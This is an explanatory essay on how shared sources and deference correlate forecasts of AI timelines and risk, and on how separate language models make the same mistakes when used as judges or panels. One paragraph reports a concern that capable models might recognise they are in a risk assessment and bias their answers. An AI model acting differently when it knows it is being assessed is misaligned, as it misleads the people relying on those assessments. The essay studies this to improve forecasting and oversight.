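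Researchers also compare personas with human panels. In the ransomware study, the personas' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The personas also varied less than the human experts. Some of the agreement on probabilities is expected because the people and the models started from the same baseline figures. Lorenz and Fritz found that their panels matched human estimates best close to known baselines and diverged when questions required extrapolating far beyond them, as one would expect if much of the match came from a shared starting point.

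After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raised a further concern in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Panels of personas estimate the risks of AI using the same kind of system whose risks are in question, so a blind spot in the models could affect both the danger and the estimate of it. More capable models might also recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment, which might bias their answers. Jackson and colleagues point out that human panels are not a firm standard to check these panels against, because groups of human experts also disagree with one another.

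They recommend combining model estimates with human oversight and putting model panels through a structured process such as Delphi. If every persona runs on the same base model, the structure alone will not make their errors differ. An organiser could use several base models and at least two groups of people, and keep them all apart until each has answered.

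## Deference and shared sources in surveys on AI timelines and risk

Keeping experts apart while they answer does little good if they already took their numbers from the same person. This is a particular risk with AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability, because far more people have read a forecast than have made one. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people treat one another's timelines as independent when all of them may come from the same ten or so people.

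A commenter on the post recalls asking more than a dozen people, around 2018, why they expected AI to pass a certain threshold soon. They said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The dozen or more opinions were therefore largely based on one person's. About a year later, Hassabis and the people who had deferred to him turned out to be right.

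### How one estimate multiplies

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI development speeds up sharply in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By the time the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note saying so seven months later. A reader who had meanwhile adopted 2027 as the median of five experts was relying on Kokotajlo's earlier estimate.

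Suppose a hundred such readers then take part in a survey. They answer in private, and the organisers publish a median close to the scenario's date. Even though the answers were private, the survey has mostly measured how many people read the scenario. The next article on timelines cites the scenario and the survey as two sources that agree, and some of its readers will answer the next survey.

### Impressions and views after deferring

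People who discuss this problem distinguish between independent impressions and all-things-considered views. Someone's independent impression is what they conclude from the evidence and arguments they find convincing, leaving aside what other people believe. Their all-things-considered view also takes other people's opinions into account. A person can accept other people's arguments on their merits and still have an independent impression, as long as they don't defer by adopting other people's estimates.

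In practice, deferring to a forecast and weighing the reasons for it are hard to keep apart. Another commenter on the forum post points out that someone who hears "AI is N years away" along with technical reasons may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are adopting the number. The reasons are also selected, because people tend to pass on the arguments that support their own view.

Suppose a hundred people have impressions with a typical error of 12 years, and all have read a report whose estimate has a typical error of 6 years, independent of their own errors. Under the weighting rule for revising one's own estimate, each reader should give the report 80% of the weight and their own impression 20%.

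| Typical error, in years | Impressions' errors unrelated | Impressions' errors correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One person's impression | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| One person's view after deferring | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of 100 impressions | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Average of 100 views after deferring | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Average impression, combined once with the report | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Deferring cuts each person's error by more than half. But if the impressions were independent, it makes the error in the survey's average four times as large, because every answer contains 80% of the report's error. This loss of accuracy can't be seen in the spread of the hundred answers, which scatter by only 2.4 years and would suggest a margin of about a quarter of a year for their average.

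The right-hand column is probably more realistic, since people's impressions also rest on shared reading. In that column, a survey of impressions does slightly worse than a survey of deferred views. The organiser does best by collecting impressions and adding the report once, which is possible only if respondents report their impressions separately. Someone planning a career should use their deferred view, but a survey should ask respondents for both their impression and their deferred view, and for the names of the people they deferred to.

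### Whom people followed in 2022

In an October 2022 survey, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, listed up to three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The overall results hardly changed when the organisers gave more weight to first choices instead of counting all names equally. The organisers also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, and one group centred on Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety.

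One reader of the results wrote that people around them were deferring to the same few names. Even the views this reader thought of as their own were heavily influenced by two timeline estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the subject for Open Philanthropy, estimated 2040 or 2050, and Kokotajlo estimated five to seven years. A respondent admitted that they had picked up at least part of what they called their own view from the people they spent time with.

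The survey can't show how common deference was. Anyone could respond, the invitation appeared in a post warning about deference, and the questionnaire had no question about why people deferred to the people they named. The estimates in circulation have also changed many times since then.

More recent evidence is anecdotal but points the same way. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster described their timelines as lying between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then withdrew the description after looking more closely at their own numbers. The acknowledgements of Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* list Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland among those who commented on or discussed the post. Such exchanges probably remove mistakes, but they also make the best-known forecasters poor checks on one another. In his public forecast log, Lifland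 cites models built by his own team as a reason for all three changes he made between April and November 2025.

### Private answers from thousands of researchers

Surveying people outside a small circle can reduce dependence on it. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They answered privately, in one round.

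Respondents answered privately, but the survey's wording still affected their answers. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) was 2047 when defined as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 when defined as their being able to do so for every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether respondents gave the probability of an event by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

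Answers about risk can be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

Question wording adds to the error that respondents share, so surveying thousands of people instead of fifty doesn't reduce it. AI Impacts at least made the problem visible by using several wordings. A survey with only one wording may have an equally large error that its results don't reveal.

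The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also doubts that most of these researchers have thought much about when AGI will arrive. This lack of thought matters most if people without a view adopt their field's assumptions, because they then make the same mistakes.

### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks the same people new questions each month. The panel has 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public. As short-term questions resolve, the institute can score the members and measure how correlated their errors are, which isn't possible with a one-off survey about distant dates.

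Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, and describes no exchange of forecasts among members. But the institute publishes its results, so members can look up the panel's earlier forecasts. One question in that wave asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. It repeated a question from the first wave, whose results had been public for months. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them. Nine months of news could explain the narrowing, and so could superforecasters reading the experts' earlier forecasts. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

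The panel's members disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variance in their forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Their professions explain little of their disagreement. In pairwise comparisons of the expert groups on questions about AI progress, only 32 of 408 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the 20 or so that chance alone would produce. Recruiting economists alongside computer scientists may therefore diversify a panel's errors less than one would expect.

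Different kinds of forecaster can also miss in the same direction. In its eighth wave, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of expert human work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the figure at 1.5 hours when the wave opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. In May, before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, already close to what all three groups had forecast for the end of the year.

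The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow, as had Todd. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who had been only slightly too optimistic. They have an obvious interest in bold forecasts, but adding them to a panel would have moved its average in the right direction.

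### Asking people to predict the panel

One LEAP question caused a dispute that bears on independence. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

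Critics replied that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. Another respondent might see a 51% chance of a transformation so dramatic that every panellist would recognise it, and a 49% chance of almost no progress. The average share they expect for the rapid scenario is 51%, but the median is 100%, and it isn't clear which they should enter. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report in December 2025.

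The question is asked this way because nobody can measure objectively which scenario came true, and a vote by the panel gives it an outcome that the organisers can use to reward good forecasts. But a member answering it has to think about what colleagues will believe. Someone who expects rapid progress but thinks the rest of the panel will be slow to admit it should enter a low number, which doesn't show what they themselves expect.

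The AGI question in the eighth wave had the same feature. Members gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050. The 2050 estimate may include time that members expect their colleagues to take to agree.

### A survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI, here meaning AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

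People who think AGI is a century away are less likely to take up AI safety, become leaders in the field, or receive an invitation. This selects respondents partly by the belief the survey measures, which explains part of their agreement. One critic guessed that the circles the invitees came from represent about 30% of the thinking on these risks. Inviting more people in the same way would not remove any error caused by this selection.

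The guests could also read memos by other participants beforehand. The survey's strongest consensus was that more effort should go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, a view that participants had argued for in several widely read memos. An organiser replied that many guests had thought about these questions for a long time and had probably answered before reading much, but didn't have full data on this.

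Half the safety leaders' answers on AGI lay between 2031 and 2036. In the AI Impacts survey, the middle half of researchers' individual median dates ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The safety leaders' narrower range could reflect better knowledge, how the group was selected, or the two years of progress between the surveys. A selected group may still be right, and Todd's evidence suggests that people who expected fast progress have recently forecast better than most, but the group's agreement adds little evidence that its dates are correct.

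| Source | Who answers | What they can see first | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Published AI researchers | No other answers | 2047 or 2116 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Chosen experts | Results of earlier waves | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| Summit survey, 2026 | Invited safety leaders | Memos by other guests | 2033 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, 2025 | Volunteers and traders | The current group forecast | 2030 |

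The definitions differ too much for the dates in the last column to be directly comparable. LEAP's definition requires AI that outperforms a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost, while the summit's also covers physical work. Several guests said they would have given earlier dates for computer-based work alone.

### The visible median on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus shows users a community prediction, which is a median of their forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that the site hides this figure for a while after a question opens, because the first few forecasts might bias later ones. After that it is visible unless a user chooses to hide it.

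Critics said that Metaculus's old points system rewarded people for copying the median without doing any work. Metaculus has replaced it with scores that compare each forecast with a neutral baseline or with other users' forecasts. The new scores still reward copying. If two people forecast 80% and 60%, and a third copies their median of 70%, the copier earns about 1 point in the comparison with the other two if the event happens and about 6 if it doesn't.

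Rewarding accuracy encourages deference. A forecaster with no special knowledge will score best by deferring to the median, which is an excellent guide, and reporting the resulting view. Accuracy scores therefore encourage forecasters to report what they believe, but their forecasts can be independent only if they can't see the median.

An analysis of 626 yes-or-no questions from the period of the old points found little sign of herding. If later forecasters had mostly copied the median, forecasts should have bunched together as more people joined, but the middle half of the forecasts spanned 22 percentage points when a question had four forecasters and 21 points when it had 32. The median also kept moving, by an average of 9 points as a question went from four forecasters to eight and by 7 points as it went from 16 to 32. These movements should have shrunk by about 30% with each doubling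 if opinions were fixed and independent, and faster if people were copying. They shrank more slowly, perhaps because news was arriving.

The test cannot detect copying that is equally common from the start, because the spread would then be narrower throughout. Another user's charts suggest that some copying occurs, since forecasts land on the exact median more often than a preference for multiples of five would explain. Also, all the questions in the analysis resolved within a year. Questions about AGI may take decades to resolve, so forecasters have less to gain from research and less feedback to correct them.

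### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines within two weeks. On November 5, METR published a report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the main findings. After studying internal data and interviewing staff for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the models' scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that by October 2026 AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

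Five days later, the AI Futures Project, which had also produced the *AI 2027* scenario, announced new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By "superhuman AI researcher" they mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the team's timelines had barely changed. On November 19, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

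These forecasters may have moved because they read the same evidence or because they read one another. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| What to check | If they share evidence | If they influence one another |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts recorded between November 5 and 10 | Already shorter | Mostly unchanged |
| Who moved most | Those whom METR's findings surprised most | Those furthest from prominent forecasters they follow |
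| Where the new forecasts lie | Still spread out, since people started from different views | Close to a prominent forecaster's number |
| What happens if METR corrects its estimate | People revise on their own | People wait for prominent forecasters to revise |

The published forecasts favour shared evidence as the explanation, though not conclusively. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest reason for changing their forecasts, and they had good reason to be surprised by it. They calculated that it implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even the most aggressive of their August models had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Their new forecasts also still differ, with probabilities ranging from 35% to 65% that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*,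 agreed with the direction of the changes but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

Some forecasters had changed their estimates before the report existed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, for example, had raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, largely because of what AI could do in software engineering.

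The timing is harder to explain by evidence alone. Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed to hear from METR what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace, and thinks many people were making changes they should have made earlier. People may reasonably have waited for an outside check on companies with an interest in impressive claims. They may also have found it easier to announce a short timeline once others had done so. Dated private forecasts from before November 10 would help distinguish these explanations.

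Forecasters at the AI Futures Project almost certainly influence one another, because they share models and write their updates together. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for automated coding had moved earlier by similar amounts. Their later November update uses half a dozen methods, most of which point to 2027. But several rely on recent data about Anthropic, and one keeps only the runs of the team's model that match METR's estimates. If Anthropic's recent pace turns out to be temporary, those methods will fail together.

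Shared evidence is a better reason to change one's mind than a colleague's announcement, but forecasts based on it still aren't independent. The figure of 1.7 is an example of how much can depend on one source. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which gives 1.7. The 1.9 is an estimate that ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and the 80% is explicitly a guess. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the speed-up, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version. Outsiders can't assess that evidence, so anyone who accepts the conclusion is deferring to METR.

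When the next such report appears, forecasting organisations could ask a panel for private forecasts the following day, then show a random half of the members what prominent forecasters have concluded and ask everyone again a week later. Any extra change in that half's forecasts would measure the prominent forecasters' influence, and the first answers would show how far the evidence alone had moved people.

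## Correlated errors among models that answer separately

Language models that answer the same question without seeing each other's answers still make strongly correlated errors, much like forecasters who have all read the same report. Most of the evidence comes from tests with known answers, where researchers can measure the correlation directly.

### Three measures of shared error

One way to measure correlated errors is to take the questions that two models both missed and count how often they chose the same wrong option. If each question has k options and the models pick among the wrong ones at random, they will match 1/(k − 1) of the time.

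A second measure is the correlation between two models' errors, with each wrong answer scored as 1 and each right answer as 0. This correlation is the ρ in the formula for the effective number of judges.

A third measure adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, while two that are right half the time will do so on only 50%. High agreement between accurate models is therefore no sign of dependence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

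κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. A κ of 0 means no agreement beyond that, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA counts two answers as agreeing only if they are the same option, and it can also use the probability each model gives to each option.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly. They are both right on 50% of the questions and both wrong on 30%. The table compares two cases that differ only in which wrong options the models choose.

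| Measure | Same wrong option on two-thirds of shared misses | Never the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 67% | 0% |
| Correlation of right-or-wrong records | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| CAPA, ignoring probabilities | 0.49 | 0.15 |

The correlation is the same in both cases because it doesn't account for which wrong option a model chose. That choice matters in a vote, since wrong votes spread over several options are less likely to beat the right answer. The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong doesn't account for how often that happens, so it can be 100% for models that rarely miss the same question. CAPA reflects both how often models miss the same questions and how often they choose the same wrong option, so a single value doesn't show which of these produced it.

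### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

All three measures can be high because of the questions rather than the models. Suppose every model gets 90% of the easy half of a test right and 50% of the hard half, and the models' errors are unrelated within each half. Over the whole test, their right-or-wrong records still correlate at 0.19, because they all do worse on the hard half.

This correlation makes a majority vote less accurate. Nine such models are each right 70% of the time, but their majority is right on only 75% of questions, compared with 90% if their errors were independent. An organiser predicting a panel's accuracy should therefore account for the correlation. But it isn't evidence that the models learned the same falsehoods, and it will change if the next test has a different mix of easy and hard questions.

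Apparent shared errors can also come from a faulty answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of these, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

Questions with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of models' apparent errors as the models improve. If 3% of a test's keys are wrong and every model gives the same correct answer to those questions, they account for 7.5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60% and 30% for a model that scores 90%. Some of the apparent growth in shared error could come from these questions.

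The format of a test can also add correlation, because models may favour certain answer letters when they guess. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, beyond overall skill, followed the letters instead of the questions. This pattern depended on one small model, but a smaller excess remained without that model.

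### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers that two public leaderboards had collected. The one on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models answering 14,042.

When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time on average. Random choice would have given 12.7%, since most of the questions have ten options. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, they chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by chance.

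The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement on wrong answers when the other features stay the same.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

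On Helm, high accuracy in both models increased their agreement six times as much as sharing a company did. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore produce a panel whose models make quite similar mistakes. However, the features Kim and colleagues studied left much of the variation in agreement unexplained. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

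Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. This is only partly independent confirmation, because their data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on the questions that the fewest models answered correctly. Questions with wrong answer keys would tend to be among these, so bad keys don't seem to be the main reason either. This result doesn't rule out an effect from questions of ordinary difficulty that have one very tempting wrong option.

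For their third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and found that the differences correlated at roughly 0.65 between models. This figure probably overstates the correlation between the models' own errors, because any error in the human rating shifts all the models' differences in the same direction. If the human rater was too harsh on one résumé, for example, every model's rating of it would look too generous.

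### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli found that nine judges from seven model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, were equivalent to about two independent votes. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct.

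The judges' right-or-wrong records correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would have been expected to all be wrong on fewer than one pair.

Kohli simulated how the judges would have voted if they had been independent, keeping each judge's tendencies, such as mistaking "neither" for "contradiction", but drawing every vote separately. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. The real majority's accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge's.

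The panel's unanimous verdicts, 90.9% of which were right, were still much more reliable than its split ones, of which only 63.1% were right.

Kohli's simulation also gave each judge different error rates on easy, medium and hard pairs, with difficulty measured by how much people disagreed. This explained only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%, or 13.5% with ten difficulty levels instead of three. Sentences that are clear to people but hard for every model would count as easy, so the unexplained part of the gap includes any difficulty specific to models.

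Three further tests gave similar results.

| Task | Mean correlation | Effective number | Majority right | Best judge right | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (main test) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs from another collection | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier of two explanations | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
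| Better of two chatbot answers | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks, but an organiser needs an answer key to know which judge is best. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' output more random left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

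Using models from different companies reduced the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same family correlated at about 0.44 and pairs from different families at 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60.

Kohli estimated that people were less correlated than models, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8. The estimate used ten labels per item, drawn at random from the pooled human answers, so it didn't use any actual person's record. By the formula, those numbers imply correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison also favours people, because the answer most of them chose was treated as correct. If most people made the same error, a model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

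### Newer models

Kohli's judge models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, even though for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

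The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose scores averaged 74.6%. Fifteen independent voters of that average skill would have reached about 98%, so correlated errors lowered the panel's accuracy considerably. The vote also scored lower than the best model because it gave models that scored below 60% the same weight as the rest.

On questions that models missed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But some of these questions were unfair. A few referred to a document the models hadn't received, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

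Manrique and colleagues also report that models group by ability instead of by company, based on how often two models gave the same answer, right or wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, so strong models would group together by this measure even if their errors were unrelated. Kim and colleagues' regression is better evidence that ability matters more than company.

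Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their right-or-wrong records correlated at 0.46 on a mixture of mostly easy tests and at 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Correlations were only slightly lower between companies than within them. Using different models still helped compared with asking one repeatedly. Repeated answers from the best model correlated at 0.80, while answers from six different models of similar accuracy correlated at 0.42.

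In a larger test of 67 models that also included GPT-5.5, every model missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No way of choosing among the models' answers could have got these right. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations, and it predicted that all 67 would fail together on about 2.1% of problems. With only 17 such problems, a few errors in the answer key would noticeably change the observed rate, but even exact pairwise correlations may not show how often all the models fail together.

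Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If the three judges' errors are independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. Now suppose that on each question, it is equally likely that all three get it wrong, only the first does, only the second does or only the third does. Each judge is still wrong half the time and the errors of any two are still uncorrelated, but all three are wrong on one question in four.

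Multiple-choice tests can also hide joint failures, because some models in a large group will guess correctly. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first as multiple choice and then as questions with written answers. At least one model was right on every multiple-choice question, but all of them were wrong on 10 of the questions when they had to write their own answers. A panel of models graded the written answers, so grading errors could account for some of the difference.

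Errors in numerical estimates can also be very highly correlated. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7 with two Gemini 3 models on 34 quantities from four datasets and reports error correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. These correlations arose partly because the models all mixed up how strongly a variable is associated with an outcome by itself and how strongly it is associated when other variables are held fixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 among three models' forecasting errors.

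These results show no sign that newer models' errors have become independent, but none covers the models released in autumn 2026. The correlations also can't establish a trend, because the studies used different questions.

### What a different model family adds

A lower correlation doesn't always mean many fewer shared mistakes. If two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

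p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one of them with an equally good model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the joint rate to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the joint rate is 9.5%, and most of the reduction is lost.

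In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) observed nearly this pattern in 15 models with downloadable weights. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The second model's accuracy can matter as much as whether it comes from a different family.

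The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers. Some shared mistakes therefore arise before a model turns its internal activity into words.

### Why separate models make the same mistakes

Overlapping training data is the most obvious cause, but companies rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to test this, so researchers have to infer the overlap from the models' answers. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, asked five models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. Each model failed to learn most of them. Across pairs of models from different families, 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one model didn't know were unknown to both, while only 16% to 61% of the facts that at least one model knew were known to both.

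The title overstates the contrast. Two models that each lack a random 80% of the facts would still overlap by 67% in the facts they lack. Aijaz and colleagues calculate that the overlap in unknown facts was 1.1 to 1.6 times the level expected by chance, while the overlap in known facts was 5 to 12 times that level. Relative to chance, then, the models overlapped more in what they knew than in what they didn't. Both results are consistent with the models having learned from similar text, in which some facts are common and others rare.

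Missing facts can explain why models fail on the same questions, but not why they choose the same wrong answers. To explain that, the training text they share would have to bias them toward particular answers. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) gives a possible example. Four model families answered questions about 300 writing systems, and their answers deviated from what the data supported in nearly the same directions. The study attributes this to web text that all four had learned from, though it did not test this by varying the text.

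Similar post-training may also contribute to correlated errors. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon model with similar-sized Llama and Mistral models from other companies. After instruction training, CAPA rose from 0.04 to 0.17 for the Llama comparison and from 0.02 to 0.16 for the Mistral comparison.

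Goel and colleagues suggest that the developers used similar instruction data. Instruction training may also just help models answer multiple-choice questions consistently, which would expose similarities that were already there. The comparison involves only a few small models and can't separate these explanations.

They also examined Mamba, which processes text differently from the transformer design that most language models use. They conclude that a different design may not be enough to make errors differ, but their figures suggest that it helps somewhat. After instruction training, Falcon's Mamba model had a CAPA of 0.07 with Llama, compared with 0.17 for Falcon's transformer. Differences in how Falcon trained the two models could also have contributed.

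Models may also resemble one another because developers train them on text that other models wrote. Errors could then pass from one company's model to another's, even if the companies collected their original data separately. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) names this and shared data sources as possible causes of the resemblance but tests neither. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a second model's output added to its training data, and compare how closely each copy's errors match the second model's.

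### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Jiang and colleagues studied requests that have no single correct answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They had each of 25 models answer 100 requests, 50 times per request. A program converted every answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

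The similarity of such answers matters when someone asks several models for ideas or objections, even though the answers aren't errors. If the models all give the same objection, asking more of them won't turn up others.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores are high partly because all the answers respond to the same request. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers alike. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

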